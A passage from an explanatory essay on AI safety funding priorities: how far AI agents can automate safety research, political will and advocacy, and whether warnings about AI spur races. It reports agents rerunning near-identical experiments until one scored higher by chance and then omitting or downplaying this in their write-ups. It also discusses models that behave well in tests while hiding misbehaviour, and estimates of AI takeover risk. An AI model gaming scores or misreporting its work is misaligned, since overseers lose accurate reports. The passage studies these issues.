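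People submitted ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while a person cost $150. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, not counting the chips for training, compared with $1,200 for one person working eight hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

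The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents learned from around 150 scored attempts per fault, while the people could not test and revise their ideas. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. Two of the three researchers were at Anthropic, whose model the agents used.

The agents also had a public test for every fault. Somebody had to decide what counts as deception and how to measure it before the agents could start. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create such tests and found that people were still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas.

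Agents did much worse when they had to discover something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which two models tried to invent a training technique as good as one human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the published technique, and each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 found no real improvement.

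Both models reran almost identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left it out. Newer models whose training data probably included the published technique still failed to match it, so carrying out an idea remains difficult even for a model trained on it. The test covered only one technique, and Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier.

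*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two more cases. Agents had six days to answer the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the answer. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

An agent costs more than its hourly fee because someone has to check its work, and that person needs enough experience to tell a real improvement from a lucky rerun. MATS found the same problem in programming, where senior engineers notice badly designed AI code that junior engineers often accept. Cheap AI labour could make supervisors scarcer for a while and juniors less necessary. The organisations MATS interviewed expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, which makes the large intake of fellows look risky.

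Checking is hardest when the question is whether an advanced AI system is safe. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) argue that this requires judgements that people make unreliably. Researchers cannot put a system in a position to cause a disaster and watch what it does, so they have to judge how much they can infer from safer tests. They must also combine results that may share a flaw.

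Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous system. All three will pass it one time in 1,000 if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if the errors come from a single shared flaw. Someone who assumes the errors are independent when they share a flaw will underestimate the chance that all three tests pass the system by a factor of 100, even with accurate figures for each test. Bowkis and colleagues expect research by AI agents to make such mistakes more likely, because agents built on the same model tend to share weaknesses. Training agents to win human approval also leaves behind the errors that people are least likely to notice.

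For now, AI labour mostly relieves the shortage of people to search the literature, write code, run experiments and improve scores on metrics that researchers already trust. AISI's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, describes a similar division of work at AI companies, where people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. AI agents do less to relieve the shortage of supervisors, and there is little evidence that they can replace founders or grantmakers. No one can automate agreement among the people who would have to act on the research, either.

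Generalist work is harder to hand over to AI models than its reputation suggests. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of Epoch's regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newer ones named in the title, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

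These limits may not last long. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speed-up could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

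Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic would also have had good reason to give its researchers more computing power. The argument combines the two inputs in a Cobb-Douglas function:

progress = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Labour here includes people and AI agents. Ten times as much labour with the same computing power multiplies progress by only about 3.5, while ten times as much of both multiplies it by ten. If safety research works similarly, cheap AI labour will make computing power the scarcer input. Nonprofits would then lack the money to buy computing power rather than lack researchers, so the main shortage would again be funding.

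What a donor should fund today depends heavily on when AI agents will do most safety research, because training a supervisor takes years. A donor who expects this by 2028 has more reason to pay for computing power and hire experienced people, while the case for funding fellowships is much stronger for one who expects it to take a decade.

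## The case that awareness and political will are the limit

AI agents may soon do much of the routine work of safety research, but they cannot make anyone use the results. People who see political will as the limit argue that the field already has more good ideas than companies and governments will act on, so one more idea adds little.

The fullest statement of this view is *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a mid-2026 post by Segerie (2026). Segerie is the executive director of CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials on AI risk. He tells readers to discount his view because CeSIA does the kind of work he wants donors to fund, but he also has two years of experience inside European and international institutions. AI safety leaders surveyed by the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026 also put advocacy, policy and governance first.

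### From known measures to unconvinced officials

Segerie reasons in four steps:

1. Researchers already know many measures that would reduce the risk.
2. Companies do not adopt them, because they are competing with one another.
3. Governments therefore have to require them, which takes officials who believe the problem is real.
4. Most of the officials who matter have never had a serious conversation about it.

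He concludes that an extra unit of effort now does more good in advocacy than in research.

The claim that good measures exist rests partly on the views of Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. He used to think that preventing AI systems from turning against people would take deep new insights. He now thinks that about 40 fairly easy steps would remove much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies will take. Another available measure is DNA screening, in which firms that make DNA to order check orders for anything dangerous. The US government's AI Action Plan mentions it, but the law still does not require it.

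SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how well AI companies manage risk, gives its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every best practice of its rivals would score 59%. Segerie takes this as a sign that companies are not using good practices that already exist. But copying rivals would add only 24 of the 65 points that Anthropic lacks. The other 41 points are for things that no company does yet. Some of those may be well understood but costly, while others may need research first. The scores also don't measure how much risk remains. Segerie elsewhere dates Anthropic's 35% to 2024, so it may be out of date.

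Competition doesn't explain every failure. Anthropic has more than once accidentally trained models on how their written reasoning looked, which makes that reasoning less useful for catching misbehaviour. Better procedures would have prevented this. Segerie also complains that nobody has published ready-made versions of some of the best misuse filters, so each company's safety team has to build its own. A donor could pay engineers to build and publish them without persuading any politicians.

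Segerie wants governments to force companies to act when they won't do so voluntarily, and he thinks officials' beliefs matter even after a law has passed. He warns that the European Union's AI Act could lead to no meaningful penalties, even for companies that plainly break it. He notes that there has been very little strong enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on social media and other online platforms.

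For the same reason, Segerie wants to reach the wider group of people who shape AI policy rather than a few leaders. By his estimate, about 100 people set its direction, and about 1,000 more advise them, draft the rules or shape what they read. A president's views are roughly the average of the advisers' views, so persuading a president requires persuading the advisers too. Segerie estimates that most of this group have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He bases this largely on his own meetings, mostly in Europe and at international bodies. Officials who already knew the subject well may have had less reason to meet him, so the estimate may be too high.

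Segerie blames this on the field's habits. Researchers gain status from new findings, while nobody counts how many people have been persuaded. Funders see a second group with the same message as redundant, although officials are more likely to believe something they hear from several independent people. He would like the United States to have as many advocates as governance researchers, or even three times as many.

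Advocacy is the best use of the next dollar only if persuasion is cheap enough, and Segerie's evidence is mixed. He cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, a method he calls the gold standard, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He also describes a lone campaigner at ControlAI, a group that warns legislators about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The campaigner persuaded Canadian MPs from several parties to sign a statement, and parliamentary hearings followed.

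### Levels of belief

Segerie sorts policymakers into four levels. One reader found the steps uneven and proposed a scale from 0 to 7, which Segerie accepted. The table shows roughly how the two scales correspond.

| Segerie's level | What the policymaker thinks or does | Nearest steps on the longer scale |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Does not know that serious people see a big problem | 0 (clueless), 1 (uninterested) |
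| 0 | Knows that serious people see a big problem | 2 (interested) |
| 1 | Is convinced that AI poses an existential risk | 3 (privately concerned), 4 (publicly concerned) |
| 2 | Actively pushes for safety | 5 (active) |
| 3 | Pushes for safety even at some cost, or alone | 6 (committed), 7 (champion) |

The longer scale separates people whom Segerie's levels group together. An official at step 3 agrees only in private, one at step 4 has said so publicly, and one at step 7 also wins over other politicians. Political will means accepting sacrifices, so it clearly begins only at Segerie's Level 3, where he places about three members of the US Congress.

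Policymakers sometimes act before they are convinced, although both scales imply that belief comes first. Segerie says that Anthropic's Mythos model may have done more to make politicians aware of cyber risks than all of civil society's work. An executive order followed, although most of the policymakers he met remained unconvinced of the larger danger. He replies that the order is fragile and does nothing about loss of control. He also thinks that a rule is hard to sustain if the people who adopt it don't accept the reasons for it, because nobody can defend it once it becomes inconvenient.

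### Plans A to D

Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, has tried to estimate how much political will would reduce the risk. He describes a range of plans that differ in how hard the world tries. Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The scenario uses a version of the same range and adds Plan S, a halt.

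| Plan | What happens | Who has to be willing |
|---|---|---|
| S | Governments halt development indefinitely | The US, China and other governments |
| A | The US and China agree to slow down and enforce the agreement | Both governments |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI development | The US government |
| C | The leading company gives up some of its lead to work on safety | That company's leaders |
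| D | Companies race at full speed | A few employees at each company |

Plan D is roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. Plan C is already much more demanding. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes it as the leading company slowing down for several months to reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

Greenblatt first put the risk of takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A, a reduction of 84%. He now puts the risk under Plan A at about 19%, which is 58% below his original figure for Plan D. The old and new figures are not fully comparable, because he changed his definitions to match *AI 2040*. He also thinks the risk under Plan A depends greatly on how well governments carry it out, and that a near-ideal version would have about half the risk. Kokotajlo puts the chance of catastrophe under Plan A at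 roughly 15%, according to an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

These are personal judgements, though Greenblatt has a good forecasting record. Zvi writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Greenblatt ranked second among 413 entries in AI forecasting for 2025. But forecasts for a single year can soon be checked against events, and nobody has a record of predicting AI takeovers under hypothetical treaties.

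A well-informed researcher expects a serious international effort to remove more than half of the risk, but the estimates don't show how much political will would achieve by itself. Part of the reduction comes from the extra time that a slowdown gives researchers, so Plan A would be much more dangerous without safety research. A world in which the US and China sign such a deal may also be safer for other reasons, such as clearer evidence of the danger or calmer relations between them.

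Nor is the gap between the plans the value of a little more advocacy. What matters is how far advocacy changes the odds of each plan. If a campaign moved one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A, it would reduce the overall risk by:

0.01 × (45% − 19%) = 0.26 percentage points

For comparison, suppose a research project cut the risk under Plan D from 45% to 44%. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of Plan D at 25% to 50%, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, so the research would reduce the overall risk by 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points. To do as much good, the campaign would have to make Plan A one or two percentage points more likely. That would be a large change, since the AI Futures Project gives Plan A only a 3% to 15% chance. Kokotajlo gave a range of 5% to 20% in the interview.

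Segerie mainly criticizes these plans for treating political will as fixed, when advocates could try to increase it. A reader of *AI 2040* made the related point that the scenario seems to assume that by 2028 political leaders will come to see AI as safety researchers do.

### Earlier versions of the argument

An early version of this argument appeared in the 2022 post *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, which called for work to delay dangerous AI so that safety research could catch up. The main objection was that people would do outreach badly and that bad outreach backfires. Segerie thinks this objection was probably reasonable at the time.

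The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on the mathematics of alignment for many years. In 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It began to seek an international halt to the development of the most capable AI.

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published a book for the public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They reason that researchers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, but the methods have to work the first time on a system that could. They therefore want governments to agree to stop the development of superintelligence. The same year Thane Ruthenis, who writes about alignment, argued that awareness was the bottleneck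 but gave up on convincing policymakers, a conclusion Segerie disputes.

MIRI's decision to set aside the work it was known for suggests that it is serious about the shortage of political will. But MIRI and Segerie start from very different premises. Segerie thinks officials should require known safety measures because these would greatly reduce the risk from current and near-future systems. MIRI thinks governments should prevent anyone from building superintelligence because nobody knows how to make it safe. A donor who agrees with both that political will is scarce still has to decide what governments should do.

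### Are the known measures enough?

Some readers of Segerie's post doubted that today's best practices would suffice, and one noted that Shlegeris's list of 40 steps was meant for AI of roughly human ability. Segerie agrees that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, but thinks these practices are worth requiring, partly because they would show whether stronger measures are needed. Incident reports and independent tests could reveal when current methods start to fail, but companies are unlikely to volunteer data that would justify restricting them.

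That only works if the tests keep up with the technology. Another reader pointed out that AI systems that keep learning after release could behave differently from the versions testers examined. Segerie accepted that this would probably break many of today's tests. A government that made those tests compulsory might then be falsely reassured, so research on better tests would still matter.

Political will also needs capable regulators. When the AI Futures Project discussed its scenario with readers, one imagined how Plan A might go wrong. An Indian company publishes a vague account of a new training technique, and rivals copy it. The American regulator has only 200 staff, because it started small and could not hire faster, and 50 of them joined to protect fish from an offshore data centre. By the time it sees signs that the technique may make models more deceptive, everyone is using it. The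 reader doubted that such a system could do more than halve the pace of progress.

The reader would rather have governments destroy advanced chips and the factories that make them, since officials can find and count physical objects more easily than ideas. One of the scenario's authors replied that this could be at least as good as Plan A, but worried that it would give a secret project a bigger advantage. So even people who take the danger very seriously disagree about what governments should do. A government that wanted to act would also still need policy research and skilled staff.

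### The risk of acting too early

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, takes superintelligence fairly seriously but fears that hasty rules would lock governments into the wrong approach. He also doubts the US government's competence and motives, so he prefers light regulation. Segerie answers that they disagree mainly about the size of the risk. He argues that if the chance of AI takeover is close to 50%, doing nothing is far more dangerous than passing a flawed law.

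This is a good reply if the worst a flawed law can do is slow economic growth, but not if the law could make a takeover more likely, for example by driving research into secret projects. Suppose a law has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of raising it by a tenth. On average, it cuts the risk by 2%. With the odds reversed, it would raise the risk by 2% on average, and a higher starting risk would make the law more harmful. A large risk therefore strengthens the case for a law only if the law is more likely to help than to harm, which is partly a question for research. Segerie similarly answers people who fear that alarm will start a race by arguing that the main danger is awareness without clear proposals, and that advocates now have many such proposals.

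Leicht makes a different case for patience in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, arguing that policy on superintelligence will become workable only once human-level AI is in wide use and the public cares much more about it. Until then, Leicht thinks advocates should prepare rather than fight over rules, because botched regulation could do lasting harm. Segerie also wants to prepare, since he thinks a crisis leads to good policy only if officials already trust people who have a plan. But he doubts political will can rise fast enough without advocacy now. *AI 2040* assumes superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, which would leave very little time for Leicht's approach.

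### Frankness and access

Advocates who speak plainly about extinction may lose access to officials. Segerie accepts this, because CeSIA gets into technical and diplomatic meetings partly by looking like a serious institution.

Many groups say less about AI risk than they believe. For example, about ten civil society organisations wrote a joint submission to an international consultation without naming any specific risk, although most of them had signed a call for international "red lines" on AI. They worried that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole submission. After two weeks of indecision, CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own version, which named the risks.

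Segerie proposes that some groups speak bluntly from outside while others work quietly inside. He also thinks frankness is much less risky now that so many public statements have warned of the danger. But if every group with access stays vague, officials will hear the full argument only from people they regard as campaigners. CeSIA has been vague too. It removed a page about AI risks from its website, which Segerie now considers a mistake. One reader warned that a government staffer who looked at the site might conclude the danger wasn't real.

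### Officials who have heard the case

More briefings will achieve little if officials already know the argument and reject it. After the 2026 AI summit in Delhi, Ball reported that people in global policy circles considered it impolite to talk about very powerful AI because they saw it as an American imperialist idea. Segerie replied that Ball changed some minds there with a report he had brought. If officials distrust the people making the argument, he added, the field needs advocates who are independent of American AI companies.

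Awareness has also reached the top of the US government. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project. Yet the world is still roughly in Plan D, and a lack of awareness can't easily explain that, even though reading a scenario does not mean accepting its conclusions and one reader cannot make policy alone.

Leaders who accept that AI is dangerous might still refuse a deal to reduce the risk. Plan A would put the supply of new chips under joint US and Chinese control and require each side to know where all existing chips are, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that each country could then easily cripple the other's economy. A senior official who agreed to the plan would accept a definite dependence on a rival to reduce a diffuse and uncertain risk.

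The AI Futures Project thinks China might agree to a deal because it is losing the AI race and would benefit from an enforced tie. By the same logic, the United States has less reason to sign while it is ahead. Briefings about AI risk may persuade both governments that a deal would be good, but they don't give either government a reason to trust the other.

### Stronger institutions instead of shared beliefs

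Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a rival diagnosis in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They agree that AI is transformative and improving quickly, but they expect its effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They accept that AI may automate much of AI research, but they don't assume that this would produce superintelligence, partly because they see a widening gap between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They want to reform institutions, and they regard resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover, as the most neglected defence.

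On this view, officials need not believe in an AI takeover to do useful work. A health minister who prepares hospitals for an engineered pandemic, or a regulator who makes banks harder to hack, can justify the cost on ordinary grounds. But these preparations help a society that survives the initial damage, and they would do much less against AI systems that had taken control permanently. Someone who shares Greenblatt's estimate of a 45% risk under Plan D therefore has good reason to keep trying to convince officials of that danger, while someone who thinks a takeover very unlikely should prefer resilience.

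Resilience needs political will too. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) lists ordinary reasons why issues fail to reach governments' agendas, such as limited time and money, competing demands and political disagreement, and notes that some policies that get there are never adopted. Governments have been slow to require DNA screening, for example, even though it is cheaper than most of the alternatives and would help against engineered pandemics whether or not superintelligence is possible. Disbelief in superintelligence therefore cannot be the only obstacle.

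## The case that spreading alarm starts races

An official who comes to take AI seriously may not want to slow it down. Some people who accept that AI could cause a catastrophe think warnings have already increased that risk, because some people who heard the warnings rushed to build AI.

### How a warning could start a race

The argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who warns that AI could end the world also implies that AI will be immensely powerful.
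2. Some listeners take in only the part about power.
3. They decide that they, or their country, had better build it first.
4. Rivals notice and speed up, which leaves less time for safety work.

An early version of this argument appeared in 2017 in *AGI and Mainstream Culture*, a post on the forum LessWrong. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Most people then associated AGI with the *Terminator* films and found it laughable. The post suggested that this ridicule was useful, because an arms race would start sooner if the public came to believe that whoever built AGI first could take over the world. The writer was unsure, since making the subject respectable would also attract safety researchers and government money.

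Most of the replies were sceptical. One reader expected awareness to help safety research more directly than it would provoke a race, and asked why alarmed leaders would compete rather than cooperate. Another doubted that LessWrong's readers could change public opinion. A more sympathetic reader suggested educating only AI researchers about the danger.

The argument can hold even if very few listeners react badly, because one new competitor can start a race, while slowing down takes nearly everyone's agreement. Suppose a warning reaches 50 people who could each afford to start an AI company, and each independently has a 2% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Even if the rest become committed supporters of safety, they may be unable to stop a company that one of the 50 starts.

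Holden Karnofsky, who later worked on Anthropic's safety policy, explained in the Cold Takes post *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* why listeners so often hear only that AI could be powerful. Nobody worries about careless AI development until they believe this, so advocates start with it, and it is also easier to understand. Listeners then focus on whether the right people will build AI first, which Karnofsky calls the competition frame, rather than on whether a mistake could harm everyone, which he calls the caution frame. He worried most about national security officials, who are used to trying to stay ahead of other countries. He said he had seen this happen in several significant cases but named none, so readers can't check them.

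Karnofsky still wants to warn people about AI, but he thinks it is risky to say only that powerful AI may arrive soon, or only that AI is dangerous in some unspecified way. Vague warnings can also backfire later, because people who don't know how AI could go wrong may see a few faults fixed and conclude that it is safe to go at full speed. He would rather explain how an AI system could turn on the people who built it, which gives nobody a reason to hurry. He also wants people to understand that a system might behave well in tests only because it has learned to hide its misbehaviour.

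Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, calls achieving the opposite of one's goal "pessimization". He thinks this happens most easily when advocates have no good proposals, because listeners then find their own uses for what they learn. In his account, early AI safety advocates offered few practical ways to reduce the risk, and much of the interest they aroused went into founding the companies now racing.

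These arguments contain three different claims, each with its own practical advice:

- Any alarm speeds up development. If so, people who are worried should say little in public.
- Alarm about AI's power speeds up development, but alarm about accidents does not. If so, advocates should explain how AI could harm its own builders, as Karnofsky recommends.
- Alarm speeds up development when it comes without concrete requests. If so, advocates can keep warning people as long as they bring proposals. This is closest to Ngo's view, and Segerie holds it too.

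### Altman's charge against Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (quoted in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

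Altman co-founded OpenAI and knows why it began, but he had a motive to turn the blame back on a critic. Smoking Robot read his remark as a retort to Yudkowsky's attacks on AI developers. The remark also gives no estimate of how much later AGI would have come without Yudkowsky. The companies' histories give a better idea.

### DeepMind

DeepMind's founders did not need anyone to interest them in AGI, but they did need money. Shane Legg had written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008, two years before founding the company with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, now MIRI. Jaan Tallinn, who also funded safety research, invested in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

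That help probably mattered most in the first few years. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, reports that by late 2012 Thiel had decided not to invest more, partly because the field had become too mainstream. Facebook and Google both tried to buy the company, and Google succeeded in 2014. Elon Musk may have encouraged Google's interest by boasting about his own investment in DeepMind to Google co-founder Larry Page. Worried people therefore gave DeepMind an earlier start, but within four years two of the world's richest companies were competing for its researchers, and both companies would probably have built strong AI teams without it.

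Hassabis hoped to avoid a race by gathering the best AI researchers in one careful project. If that plan was realistic, helping DeepMind may have been good for safety, and the harm began when other worried people refused to leave AGI to DeepMind and Google.

### OpenAI

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages in which fear of Google leads directly to a new competitor. On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he thought, it would be better for someone other than Google to build it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. The two men and several others announced OpenAI that December.

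The contest with DeepMind began at once. On the day of the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI soon raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI needed the best people in the world or would lose. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that Musk feared Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

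By 2017 the feared rivals included China. Musk forwarded his colleagues an article about the country's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and suggested it might be another reason to change course, according to emails published by OpenAI (2024). Greg Brockman, another founder, replied that OpenAI should be a nonprofit until the end of 2017, then a for-profit company, and eventually a government project.

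Musk has since made his fear of Google central to his lawsuit against OpenAI, which accused the company of betraying its nonprofit mission. He testified in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He also said that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI in 2015 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

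OpenAI's lawyer implied during questioning that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Musk had tried to buy DeepMind in 2014, so he might have wanted an AI company even without any fear of extinction.

In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's claims against OpenAI (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict does not settle the question, because the jurors found that Musk had sued too late and never considered whether his allegations were true (The Decoder, 2026). The judge upheld the verdict, and Musk said he would appeal. The 2015 emails are better evidence of what the founders thought than the testimony, because the founders wrote them before they fell out. But OpenAI and the parties' lawyers had reasons to publish the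 emails that helped their side.

Large companies would have kept developing AI without OpenAI. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000 graphics chips and that Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000, compared with OpenAI's 600. He expected AI hardware to become ten times faster each year for the next four or five years. At that rate, many others could soon have run experiments that only a few companies could afford at the time.

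But a company with the chips might have used them for something else. According to the review of Mallaby's book, DeepMind underestimated around 2019 how much scale alone would improve AI, and fell behind for a while. So OpenAI probably made today's systems arrive sooner. Without it, they could plausibly have taken a few more years, but a delay of decades seems implausible with so much money and computing power available.

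### Anthropic

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because they wanted a company that put more weight on safety. Donors worried about AI risk helped fund it. Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors, and FTX later bought $500 million of non-voting shares.

Tallinn reasoned that AI companies would find money anyway, so it was better if their investors cared about the danger. He said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", but he thinks he failed. An article in Salon (2024) accuses him of helping to start and fuel the race he fears. Tallinn has replied that AI would have come nearly as fast without his money, though he accepts that the criticism is fair when applied to the policy of investing rather than to his own effect.

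Anthropic's existence seems to have hurried OpenAI at least once. According to the review of Mallaby's book, OpenAI released ChatGPT rather hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Five months later, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". But Anthropic had already built its product, so the public would probably have got a similar chatbot fairly soon anyway. ChatGPT's popularity then gave investors and rival companies a commercial reason to hurry, unrelated to extinction.

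Anthropic's founders would probably have gone on building AI at OpenAI or elsewhere if they had not started their own company. By leaving, they added another competitor at the frontier, though SaferAI gave it the highest score for risk management. Whether this made the world safer depends on whether a more careful competitor improves how the others behave or just makes them hurry.

Musk repeated the pattern in March 2023, when he started xAI and signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. His complaints about OpenAI included safety, but he also thought ChatGPT was too "woke".

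### Situational Awareness

Companies were the main listeners in these cases, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote for a wider audience that included the US government. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, he argued that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that AI could then automate AI research and produce superintelligence within about a year. He warned that controlling such systems was an unsolved problem. But he also argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, that the United States had to stay ahead of China, and that the government would end up running the project to build it. He thought a comfortable lead would give the United States time to make the technology safe.

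People close to power read the essay, and Ivanka Trump publicly recommended it in September 2024. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended developing AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Such a recommendation would be expected if the essay had persuaded Washington to race, but nobody has shown that the essay caused it, and the commission's advice is not government policy.

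The rivalry with China was also well established by then. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, 20 months before the essay appeared. Officials who already saw AI as a contest with China would have heard the same message from companies that wanted electricity, permits and government contracts, though Aschenbrenner may have given them a sense of urgency and a date.

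### Which version of the claim fits?

Few people alarmed about AI started AI companies. Many went into safety research, gave money or lobbied for regulation. This is evidence against the broadest claim, that any alarm speeds up development. But the few who started companies had a large effect, so what the others did doesn't show that alarm slowed AI down overall.

The distinction between power and accidents fits *Situational Awareness* fairly well, since its case for haste rests on military advantage, but it fits the companies badly. Musk told the jury that AI "could kill us all", and in 2015 Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Anthropic's founders had made a career of studying how AI could go wrong, and they built it anyway because they expected less careful people to build it if they didn't.

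Altman's first email to Musk shows why explaining accidents may not be enough. Altman began by rejecting the possibility that anyone could stop AI, which made building it more responsibly seem the best option left. Someone who understands the danger perfectly may reason the same way. To prevent this, an advocate has to persuade the listener that rivals could be stopped too.

This also narrows the claim about concrete requests. Musk had one in January 2015, when he, Stephen Hawking and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter calling for research to make AI safe and beneficial, accompanied by a twelve-page list of research priorities. In response, he gave the $10 million that paid for the Future of Life Institute's grants. But research grants did not address his fear that Google would win, and he also gave OpenAI at least $38 million, nearly four times as much.

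*Situational Awareness* made many concrete requests, several of them to go faster. A proposal therefore helps only if it offers an alternative to racing that the listener thinks could work. In 2015 Altman was willing to support regulation, but he suggested delaying a planned letter about it until the new laboratory was under way.

These cases are too few to settle whether spreading alarm starts races, and they overlap. Musk was involved in DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and Tallinn invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. The pattern may owe more to a few unusual people with a lot of money than to any general tendency in how people react to warnings.

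### The same warnings created the safety field

Most people who now work on AI safety do so because somebody warned them, directly or at second hand. *"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure*, a reply to Ngo, argues that critics compare the safety movement with an ideal one that makes no mistakes. It argues that the fairer comparison is with what would have taken the movement's place, in its view a community of enthusiasts who barely noticed the risks. It agrees that many people heard that AI was a huge deal without grasping how hard it would be to make it safe. Ngo agreed that his term "pessimization" could demoralise people, and said it would count against the idea if he couldn't describe the mechanisms more precisely.

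Karnofsky reaches a similar conclusion. He accepts that a world without any warnings might have had more time before dangerous AI arrived. It would also have had almost nobody working on the problem, and he thinks that would have been worse.

An invented example shows what this depends on. Without early warnings, dangerous AI arrives in 2040, and an average of 100 people work on safety from 2015 until then. With the warnings, it arrives in 2032, but the average is 1,000 people. The table gives their work in researcher-years (one person working for one year), first in total and then on the assumption that companies in a race adopt much less of it.

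| | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Years from 2015 until dangerous AI | 25 | 17 |
| Average number of safety researchers | 100 | 1,000 |
| Researcher-years of safety work | 2,500 | 17,000 |
| Share of the work that companies adopt | 50% | 5% |
| Researcher-years that end up being used | 1,250 | 850 |

If only the number of researchers matters, the warnings are worth losing eight years, because they yield almost seven times as much work. But if racing makes companies much less willing to use the results, the world without warnings does better. People who think political will is the main limit should therefore worry more about races than people who think the main limit is a shortage of researchers.

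Nobody knows the true figures. *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks on how safety work can backfire, questions whether anyone can weigh such effects precisely enough to tell, without making an arbitrary judgement, whether a given project does more good than harm. This doubt extends beyond publicity. In one of the collected remarks, Karnofsky used alignment research as an example of work that sounds clearly good but might still backfire.

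### Early and late alarm

Alarm counts as early here if it came before AI's power was obvious and many well-funded groups were competing to build it. The last column is a rough judgement, not a measurement.

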